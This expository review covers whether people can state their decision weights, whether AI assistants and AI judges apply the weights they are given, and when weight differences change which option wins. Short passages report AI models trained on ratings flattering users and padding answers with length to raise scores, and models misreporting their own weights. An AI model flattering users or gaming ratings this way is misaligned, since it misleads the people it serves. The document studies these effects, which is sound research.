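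John and Edwards took their results as strong evidence that people are aware of how they judge. The results do show that people can state weights they learned without being told a rule. But the students were learning what diamonds cost, which differs from knowing what one wants. They received the right answer 100 times, whereas nobody tells the renter after each viewing how much the commute should have mattered. They also had no reason to prefer one answer to another, while a renter may prefer to think of themselves as someone who cares about more than money.

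### Describing choices just made

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute, and whether they had used shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute alone. Morris and colleagues fitted several models to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of people added up weighted attributes, as researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed everybody did.

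The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out only reduced the figures for homes to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

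People might be able to describe their own weights accurately by watching their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that their choices didn't easily reveal to another person.

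This is the best evidence here against the pessimistic view of 1971, but it comes from favourable conditions. The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, the screen named every attribute that varied, and the questions came immediately afterwards. An assistant that asks a new user for weights has none of these advantages.

The benchmark was also a model fitted to the person's choices, so a high correlation can't show that stated weights are better than choices. An assistant with 100 recent choices on record could calculate the weights without asking, so asking is more useful when the record is short.

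*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a task closer to that situation. People made 14 choices among three homes, and a statistical model estimated each person's weights by combining their answers with patterns from the whole group. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that the older studies, which often required more than 100 judgments, may have tired people into using shortcuts they wouldn't normally use. In their third study, people who knew their weights better made choices they were happier with. This correlation doesn't establish that knowing their weights made people happier with their choices, but it is a reason for an assistant to care whether users know theirs.

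### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Before talking to any model, the people who rated AI responses for PRISM used sliders to say how important it was that an AI model's responses be factual, helpful, well written, creative, safe, inclusive of several viewpoints and in line with their own values. This list did not cover everything they saw on the screen. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with ratings of 29,347 responses. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare different responses to the same person's request.

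Most people rated nearly every priority as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, while agreement with the person's own values averaged 54. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each priority relative to the same person's other priorities.

They also calculated twelve features of each response. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. For example, they measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, and safety by counting cautionary phrases. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. The table shows how many rating points were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, holding the others constant.

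| Feature of the response | Matched to a survey question? | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Yes (helpfulness) | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-off or repetitive text | Yes (good writing) | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Yes (safety) | +0.05 |

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructed its models to stay under 50 words, partly to stop length from distorting the comparison. People mostly chose between short answers and slightly longer ones, so the figure for length can't show that they would prefer 800 words to 400. When people later compared two responses from the same model, the figure fell to 1.84, still clearly above zero.

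### Poor insight or poor measurement

If people know what they reward, those who gave factuality a high priority should reward factual content more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this for all seven attributes using the matching text features. On average, people whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave only 0.09 extra rating points for each standard deviation increase in the matching feature (p = 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference).

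Counting capitalised words is a crude way to measure how factual an answer is, so this result does not show that people have no idea what they want from AI. The participants had also rated how well their preferred responses did on each attribute, and most of the text features bore little relation to those ratings. For instance, the number of cautionary phrases in a response was almost unrelated to how safe people thought it was. Someone who cares about safety and recognises it accurately would therefore show no special liking for such phrases.

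Chen and colleagues therefore measured the same attributes in two further ways. One combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions of each attribute. The other used only the model's reputation, meaning how well other participants thought that model's responses did on the attribute. The researchers calculated both measures using data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

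| How the researchers measured each attribute | Extra rating points from people who gave it priority |
|---|---|
| One matching text feature | 0.08 |
| Twelve text features, weighted to match people's impressions | 0.42 |
| The model's reputation among other participants | 0.93 |

The near-zero result for text features is poor evidence that people lack self-insight. People's priorities predicted their ratings better when the researchers' measures came closer to what people perceive, as we would expect if the text-feature measures were bad. If people lacked self-insight, their priorities should have failed to predict their ratings however well the researchers measured the attributes.

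The link with reputation also seems to be specific to each attribute. When Chen and colleagues paired people's priority for one attribute with the model's reputation for another, the average fell to −0.06, so people who cared about an attribute weren't simply more generous to good models in general.

Still, 0.93 points is small compared with the 5.56 points for length. Reputation's advantage may come partly from averaging many people's opinions, which makes it more reliable than a measure taken from one short text. The seven reputations were also hard to tell apart, because models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others. The result shows that priorities and ratings are related across a large group, but not that any particular person could state accurate weights.

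People's explanations of individual choices followed a similar pattern. After each conversation, participants rated how far each attribute had led them to choose their preferred response. These ratings were closely related to how well they thought the response did on that attribute, but barely related to the text features. Since people tended to find longer responses more informative, someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be reporting a real impression without realising that length contributed to it. They may also have made up the reason afterwards, since they rated the response and explained their choice at the same time.

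### Requests for shorter answers

People could say more about length when they used their own words. Chen and colleagues searched the participants' written comments for requests such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7 per cent of people asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent asked at least once for longer ones. The search missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

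People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the balance of such requests lowered the reward for length by 0.78 points. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length roughly zero weight. The relationship remained when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining ratings they had already given.

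By contrast, people's relative priorities among the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length. If a user says that being informative matters more than being creative, the assistant learns almost nothing about how long its answers should be. It learns more from an instruction like "keep it short", even though that is less like a weight.

One result doesn't fit well with the others. Requests for shorter answers had no detectable link with how much people rewarded length in the same conversation. This may be because people wrote these comments after the whole conversation, while the ratings concerned only the first set of responses. Still, the mismatch is a reason to try to replicate the finding in other data, especially as Chen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

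### How much personal information helps

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps a model predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. With no personal information, the model was correct in 65.8 per cent of pairs. They then added one kind of personal information at a time.

| Change to the prediction model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written requests from other conversations | +0.13 |
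| Stated priorities, applied to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| The person's own weights, inferred from other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| A better model for everybody, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding the most useful personal information corrected about one prediction in 770. Neither people's stated priorities nor their past ratings detectably improved the predictions, while using a better general model helped far more.

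The analysis also found stable differences between people in how much they rewarded length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23, after adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers. It is hard to identify them because the typical participant had only six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to weights estimated from the other half. Chen and colleagues found similarly poor agreement when they simulated people with stable differences of the same size, so six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights reliably.

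*PRISM-X* tested personalisation by bringing back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original PRISM study. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, an open model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third to adapt to each person's own ratings as well. The fourth received a written description of the user. For some users this covered only demographic facts such as age and gender, while for others it also summarised their stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

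People preferred both trained models to the ordinary model and to the model given a written description. But adapting to the individual was only marginally better than training on everybody's ratings, as Chen and colleagues predicted. The poor results for written descriptions are weaker evidence against stated preferences, because the fuller descriptions mixed what people had said with what they had chosen. Some people's preferences had probably also changed in two years.

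As a side effect, training on ratings made the models write longer answers, flatter users more and do more to build a relationship with them. People rewarded this in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it may harm users in the long run. In a survey, participants also favoured methods that ask for their preferences over methods that infer them from things like chat history.

More data on each person doesn't necessarily make their general statements more useful. LiteraryTaste, a dataset that John Joon Young Chung and colleagues published in 2025, records the stated preferences of 60 readers and each reader's choices between 100 pairs of creative texts. According to Chen and colleagues, the stated preferences were of limited use for modelling those choices. Literary taste may be especially hard to put into words. Crude measurement may also have contributed, as it did for the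 text features in PRISM.

### Which statements an assistant should trust

People seem to know their weights best when someone has listed the relevant attributes and they have just chosen among real options. An assistant that follows stated weights should therefore show a renter a dozen flats before asking how much rent, commute and space matter. It should also ask about things the renter can observe, such as "How long may the journey be?" rather than "How important is convenience?" Similarly, a request for shorter answers was more useful than a priority for informative ones.

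The finding that people often know what drives their choices removes one argument for relying on choices alone. Choices still reveal influences that nobody thought to ask about, such as length, but they don't show whether people want the length itself or the information that usually comes with it. An AI system trained on these choices can raise its score by adding words without adding information. Data from everyone gave the best predictions, but a system that relied on that data would tend to give long answers even to people who dislike them.

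Anyone who combines people's stated priorities with their choices has to match each statement to the right measure first, because even a sincere statement can make the estimate worse if it is matched to the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues applied stated priorities to text features and added them to a model that already used written requests, accuracy fell by 0.33 points.

An assistant that asks the user to resolve the conflict could start by adapting Reilly and Doherty's recognition task. It could show the renter how several sets of weights would rank a few familiar flats, without saying which set came from the renter's choices, and ask which ranking is closest to how they have been choosing and which is closest to how they want to choose. If the renter picks the ranking based on a weight of 0.7 for the first question and the one based on 0.4 for the second, they know what they have been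 doing and want to change it. If they pick 0.4 both times, the assistant should show them the past choices that don't fit that weight.

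## Do AI models apply the weights they are given?

A renter can state accurate weights and still get the wrong flat if the assistant doesn't apply them. A program that calculates a weighted sum will apply them, but a language model that reads "rent 0.4, commute 0.3, space 0.3" and then recommends a flat is making its own overall judgment, which may fit quite different weights.

The same problem can arise when AI judges score responses against a rubric. If a judge checks each criterion separately, software applies the exact weights, which are usually equal according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). The judge's verdicts may still be wrong. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on 2,793 such verdicts and found that they agreed on 78.5 per cent. If the judge gives a single rating instead, the model weighs the criteria internally, and nobody can set those weights directly.

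### Judges with the same rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained a small model on medical questions five times, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. Each judge gave every response a single rating. The trained models scored between 29.6 and 33.9 per cent on the English part of HealthBench, up from 25.7 per cent before training. The 4.3-point gap between the best and worst results was about as large as the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst judge.

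The researchers also looked at responses on which two judges strongly disagreed. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential item in the rubric required a clear statement that they should not. The response argued that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. (These are averages over the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so GPT-4o mini was almost certain of a 5.)

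The judges saw a plain list of criteria without weights or labels such as "Essential", so GPT-4o mini could not have ignored the weight on the essential item. It still gave almost full marks to a response that contradicts a listed criterion, which no sensible weighting would allow.

Cases like this seem to come more from differences in strictness than in priorities. Across four training runs with these two judges, Liu and colleagues excluded about a quarter of 25,600 responses because the ratings were too far apart. GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of the excluded responses. If the judges had mainly differed in how they weighted the criteria, we would expect each to give the higher rating fairly often.

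A judge that overlooks broken criteria harms this kind of training, which compares responses to the same question, because a response that breaks a criterion can then score as well as one that doesn't. Adding one point to every rating would be harmless, since the differences between responses would stay the same.

### Why exam graders agreed

Lin (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences in the judges' overall generosity explained only 0.2 per cent. Most of the remaining variation came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Six configurations of more powerful models gave nearly the same scores.

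These judges had much less weighing to do, because the rubric had already fixed the weights. They assigned each criterion one of several defined levels, each worth a set number of points. Only six of the 24 questions had more than one criterion. Most of the questions also had an official answer, and on twelve questions Lin tested how much that answer mattered. Lin measured the share of variation in scores that reflected real differences between answers, where 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable.

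| What the judges saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and any official answer | 0.880 |
| Any official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answers accounted for nearly all of the effect. A renter's preferences have no official answer, and neither do most requests for advice or writing, so the essays in Lin's study are a closer comparison. However much guidance the judges had, they gave the six writers' essays almost the same marks as one another. The study had no human graders, so we can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

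The two studies also used different judges, and Lin's were newer. Together, the studies suggest that AI judges can apply a clear standard consistently, but they don't show that judges can balance several criteria as instructed.

Even when a rubric is clear, the way it is presented can change the scores a model gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept each level's description. After the researchers converted the scores back to the original numbering, many judges' scores had changed by more than the variation between repeated runs would explain.

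### Same qualities, different weights

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI judges disagree about which attributes responses have or about how much those attributes matter. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response overall and, in separate queries, identified which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

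Pairs of judges agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons even when they picked different winners, after the researchers excluded two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all of them found the same answer more specific. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy, at 64.2 per cent.

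The researchers then estimated each judge's weights from its overall choices with logistic regression, a form of policy capturing for choices between two options.

Each AI judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of its data, with correlations above 0.9, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. One Google model, Gemma 4 31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while an older one, Gemma 3 27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A user who switches models may therefore get different priorities without asking for them.

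A rubric doesn't necessarily correct this. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric listing the six attributes that best predicted the preferred responses in a dataset. One judge then picked the preferred response more often, but its inferred weights moved further from those that best fitted the dataset. A judge can therefore give better answers without adopting the intended weights. The experiment doesn't test whether judges follow numerical weights, because the rubric didn't say how much each attribute should count.

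Some AI judges give overall verdicts that barely follow their own scores on each criterion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that predicts a judge's verdicts from those scores, allowing for interactions between criteria. The scores explained 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Random variation could account for some of the unexplained part. The rest must come from something other than the listed criteria, so reweighting them would not fix it.

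### Asking a model what it weighs

An easy way to check an assistant would be to ask what weights it used. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer this question accurately. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

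To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights by logistic regression. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged ten answers per character. Because the conversations were separate, the models couldn't work out their weights from their earlier choices. The table shows correlations.

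| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Inferred weights and reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out guessing from common sense as an explanation. The third row covers characters whose weights the models had not practised reporting. Practice also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The scores after practice approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

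A correlation of about 0.5 leaves roughly three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained. It is also unclear how the models produced their reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, which they later recalled without examining how they decide. How a model produced its report matters less to a user than whether the report is right, but a recalled fact could become outdated if the model's behaviour changed.

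A follow-up by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, shows that a model can learn to apply the intended weights without learning to report its weights accurately. They repeated the training with open models of several sizes. Partway through, the largest model's choices matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report weights in the wrong direction.

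### Naming the most important attribute

A user may want only the main reason for a recommendation. Freedman and Toni (2026) studied this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, using four models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most.

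The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to analyse the model's choices on 100 new problems. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety 1.5, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 2 and safety 3, so safety is the inferred reason for choosing A even though efficacy has the larger weight.

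The regression predicted 80 per cent of the new choices. The attribute the model named matched the inferred one 61 per cent of the time.

Even a perfectly accurate model would have scored only about 80 per cent on this measure, because when the regression predicted the wrong choice, an attribute that supported the model's real choice couldn't match. But the chosen option was often better on only one or two attributes. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of these at random would have matched about half the time, and the models did only somewhat better than that.

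Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When the gap between the top two contributions was in the smallest quarter, the model named a different attribute from the inferred one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the gap was in the largest quarter. (For this comparison, Freedman and Toni inferred the reason for the model's actual choice instead of the predicted one.)

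They also tested which attribute had more influence by hiding each one. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred by regression, hiding the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, and hiding the named one changed it 36 per cent of the time. The regression was therefore the better guide to the model's choices, though the named attribute often mattered too.

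### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Models may also make choices that don't follow the general values they state. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then posed specific cases, and found that small changes to a question could reverse the choice. But not every mismatch was a contradiction. One general question asked whether people put looks before financial success when choosing a partner, while the specific cases asked the model to choose a partner itself, so a model could answer them differently without being inconsistent.

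The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model may give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked models which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they had models choose between two actions, each supported by certain values, in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values and a loss for the other action's values, and a chess-style rating system turned the results into a ranking.

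When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the match between the rankings varied widely. The rankings matched much better when the researchers let models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the questions about values and left those answers out of the ranking. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

Forcing a model to answer can turn a very slight preference, or none, into a firm ranking. Removing such answers reduces the noise, but it also removes the comparisons on which the model has no clear position. The higher figure therefore shows only that a model's stronger stated preferences predict its choices fairly well.

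Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Some of these models answered "equal" or "it depends" so often that few clear choices remained to rank. A low correlation in this version is therefore weak evidence that a model contradicts itself.

### Telling a model what to prioritise

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated rankings by giving each model its own ranking before the dilemmas. They instructed each model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher. A few small models became more consistent with their stated rankings, but many others became less consistent, including all the Claude models tested.

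The researchers suggest that a list of values may not override a model's existing tendencies and may even interfere with its decisions. The length of the list is probably part of the problem. They cite an earlier study in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 per cent when they listed three values but only about 4 per cent when they listed six.

The rankings may also have been unreliable, since they left out neutral answers, which made up at least 48 per cent of every model's replies. The scoring would have slightly penalised even a model that followed its instructions perfectly, because when the model chose an action for its top-ranked value, the scoring also credited a win to every minor value that favoured that action. This could keep the correlation below 1, but it doesn't easily explain why the instructions made some models worse.

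An assistant is more likely to understand a renter's three criteria than the results for a list of 16 values suggest. But the renter wants the criteria balanced, while the instructions for the 16 values imposed a strict order. An assistant that treats "rent matters most" as a strict order will recommend flat A, which has the lower rent, even though weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 favour flat B.

AI shopping agents have given stated preferences too much weight. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents chose between two products in an online shop. Six models received short descriptions of the user. If the description said that the user was on a tight budget, or valued highly rated products, that attribute dominated the choice and the others mostly stopped mattering. The result doesn't show how current models handle numerical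 weights, because the models date from 2025 and an agent could reasonably take "a tight budget" as a strong preference. It does show that a check should look for one criterion crowding out the others.

### Checking an assistant's weights

The most direct check is to infer an assistant's weights from its recommendations and compare them with those it was given. For the renter's assistant, a developer could proceed as follows:

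1. Give the assistant the weights, along with the range of rents, journey times and sizes that each weight covers.
2. Generate a few hundred pairs of flats in which rent, commute and space vary independently. Also vary things that should have no weight, such as a "sponsored" label.
3. Ask for a recommendation on each pair in a new conversation, so that the assistant can't copy its earlier answers. Show each pair in both orders.
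4. Fit a logistic regression to most of the recommendations, and scale the results for rent, commute and space to add up to 1.
5. Test whether these weights predict the remaining recommendations.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with shopping agents. It uses 500 sets of eight products in each category, shuffles their positions, assigns labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and alters prices and ratings. An AI model can quickly answer hundreds of questions in a test that would exhaust a person.

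Suppose the regression gives 6 for rent, 3 for commute and 1 for space, with each attribute scored from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The assistant has given rent too much weight and space too little. With these weights flat A beats flat B by 8 points, whereas the renter's stated weights put B ahead by 8. (An assistant that follows the formula perfectly causes a technical problem, because ordinary logistic regression then has no finite best answer. A small penalty on large values solves it.)

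An assistant that gives rent a weight of 0.4 for everybody would pass the test with this renter by luck, so the developer should repeat the test with different instructions, such as weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on rent. If the inferred weight doesn't change, the assistant is ignoring the weight the user stated. If it jumps to nearly 1 once rent has the largest weight, the assistant is using the stated weights only to identify the most important criterion.

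If the inferred weights predict the remaining recommendations badly, the assistant may be using cut-offs, reacting to a factor outside the list or choosing inconsistently. Comparing weights would then be misleading, and the developer should look at individual recommendations instead. The assistant's stated reasons can suggest what to look for, but the evidence on self-reports is too mixed for them to replace the test.

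An assistant that fails to apply the weights it is given could leave the weighing to software. Cao and colleagues did something similar with their judges. They kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes but fitted new weights to the preferred responses in each dataset, which raised average agreement with those preferences on new pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. In the renter's case, the renter would supply the weights and the model would only have to score the flats.

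Those scores need checking too. Human raters who like one thing about an option tend to rate its other qualities too highly, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes related effects in AI judges and has them assess one criterion at a time. Software can calculate scores for rent and journey time directly. For a criterion like noise, the assistant could score every flat from its description with the rent hidden, so that a low rent can't make the flat seem quieter.

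## When does the disagreement change which option wins?

A flat that is cheap, large and close to work will win whether rent has a weight of 0.4 or 0.7. In the 1970s, several psychologists argued that most decisions are like this, so it hardly matters which weights people use.

### Predictions with the wrong weights

The best-known version of the argument is from Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes collected five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, such as students' grades from test scores and personality ratings. The table shows how closely their predictions correlated with the true outcomes. It also shows the results for weighted sums of the same information, using four kinds of weights:

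- *Captured* weights came from a regression on the people's own predictions.
- *Random* weights were drawn by chance, but always had the right sign, so that better test scores never counted against a student. The figures are averages over 10,000 sets of weights per study.
- *Equal* weights were the same for every attribute.
- *Fitted* weights came from a regression on the true outcomes, tested on new cases.

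| What people predicted | People | Captured | Random | Equal | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

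Equal weights beat the people in every study and beat the fitted weights in three out of four. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per attribute. The fitted weights did best in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and only 11 scores for each.

Captured weights also outperformed the people they came from. This improvement seems to have come mainly from applying any sensible weights consistently, since random weights did about as well or better in most of the studies. It therefore gives little support to inferring weights from choices.

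Dawes explains these results by what other researchers had called a *flat maximum*, meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. Even quite different weights can give similar results. For example, if two attributes are unrelated and vary equally, scores that count the first twice as much as the second correlate 0.80 with scores that do the reverse.

These studies had a true outcome to predict, whereas an assistant has to work out what a particular renter prefers. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, tested something closer to the assistant's task. They asked 70 people to evaluate imaginary college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. They obtained each person's weights in four ways: regression on 10 or 15 overall assessments, trade-off questions, pairwise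 comparisons of the attributes, and point allocation. A fifth method weighted all the attributes equally. They then used each set of weights to predict which applicant the person would choose in each of 20 pairs.

The methods generally gave different weights but predicted about equally well on average. The exception was equal weighting, which did clearly worse, perhaps because the target was now each person's own view of what matters. The result suggests that stated and inferred weights can be equally useful, but they may still favour different options. Two methods that each predict 80 per cent of choices correctly could disagree on up to 40 per cent of them.

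Some recent AI results also suggest that weights matter little. Qian and colleagues gained almost nothing from more elaborate ways of combining rubric verdicts. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores three AI agents, weighting automatic checks and rubric ratings equally. Four other weightings moved each agent's average by less than 1.5 points and never changed the agents' ranking.

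### How closely two weighted scores agree

Whether two sets of weights give similar scores depends partly on how the attributes are related. Let wᵢ be the stated weights and uᵢ the inferred ones, with each set adding up to 1. If every attribute varies equally and every pair of attributes has the same correlation ρ, the correlation between the two scores is

r = [(1 − ρ)Σwᵢuᵢ + ρ] / √{[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ] × [(1 − ρ)Σuᵢ² + ρ]}

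The renter's stated weights (wᵢ) are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the inferred weights (uᵢ) are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Σwᵢuᵢ is therefore 0.37, Σwᵢ² is 0.34 and Σuᵢ² is 0.54. If the attributes are unrelated, r is 0.37 ÷ √(0.34 × 0.54), or 0.86. The last column of the table assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation between attributes | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs of flats ranked differently |
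|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.95 | about 10% |
| 0 | 0.86 | about 17% |
| −0.4 | 0.72 | about 25% |

When flats that are good in one way tend to be good in the others, changing the weights makes little difference. Qualities of AI responses can be even more closely related. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.82 and 0.95 between the parts of a reward on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses, depending on how the model was trained. If attributes correlated at 0.82, the renter's two sets of weights would give scores that correlate at 0.99.

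As attributes become more negatively related, agreement falls and then rises again. Three attributes can't all have correlations below −0.5 with each other. At that limit, the three scores add up to the same total for every flat, so the ranking depends on which attribute gets extra weight. Both of the renter's sets of weights favour rent, so r rises back to 0.99.

### Why shortlists are different

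Dawes acknowledged that the argument for equal weights holds only if the attributes are not negatively correlated. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that in real decisions they usually are negatively correlated. An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A renter can reject dominated flats without using weights. Among the flats that remain, any flat that beats another on one attribute must lose to it on a different one, which tends to make the correlations negative. For three attributes, McClelland's simulations gave average correlations close to −0.5, the lowest possible average, so −0.4 is plausible for the renter's shortlist.

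Two sets of weights can pick different winners even when the scores they produce are highly correlated. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give an example with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four attributes. All the correlations between attributes are positive at first, but removing the four dominated cars leaves three of the six negative, the lowest at −0.89. For a buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best remaining car scores 78.7. Equal weights pick a car that scores only 65.1 on this buyer's weights, a loss of 17 per cent, even though the two sets of scores correlate 0.90.

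They also report an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes. Seaver compared scores from steeply declining weights (81, 49, 25, 9 and 1) with scores from other weights, first for all the options and then for the 100 that no other option dominated.

| Weights compared with the steep ones | All 1,000 options | 100 non-dominated options |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, less steep (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
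| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reverse order (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | 0.34 | −0.16 |

Getting the order of importance right prevented most of the loss. McClelland also found that losses were usually small in that case. Both of the renter's sets of weights put rent first, which limits the disagreement but doesn't stop flats A and B from swapping ranks.

Dawes and McClelland drew different lessons from the same real decision. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, while critics feared worse injuries. Researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets and gave the policymakers' concerns equal weight. The city adopted the resulting choice, which had more stopping power than the old bullet and was less likely to injure people. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights.

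McClelland recalculated the decision with two attributes, stopping power and avoiding severe injury. Only three of the 80 bullets could win, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the middle one wins, as it does whenever the weight on stopping power is between 0.33 and 0.54. At 0.55, the most powerful bullet wins. If the city's true weight on stopping power had been 0.7, the middle bullet would have given it only 65 per cent of the best available value. The new bullet was still better than the old one under any weights.

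Some shortlists are less sensitive to the weights. Stillwell and Edwards also reanalysed seven plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles, none of which dominated another. The same plan came first under the school board's weights, equal weights and four simplified sets.

### When a system searches for the highest score

An assistant choosing among five flats can only go wrong by picking one of the other four. A system that searches thousands of listings, or generates its own options, can find options that are much more extreme on the criteria it weights heavily.

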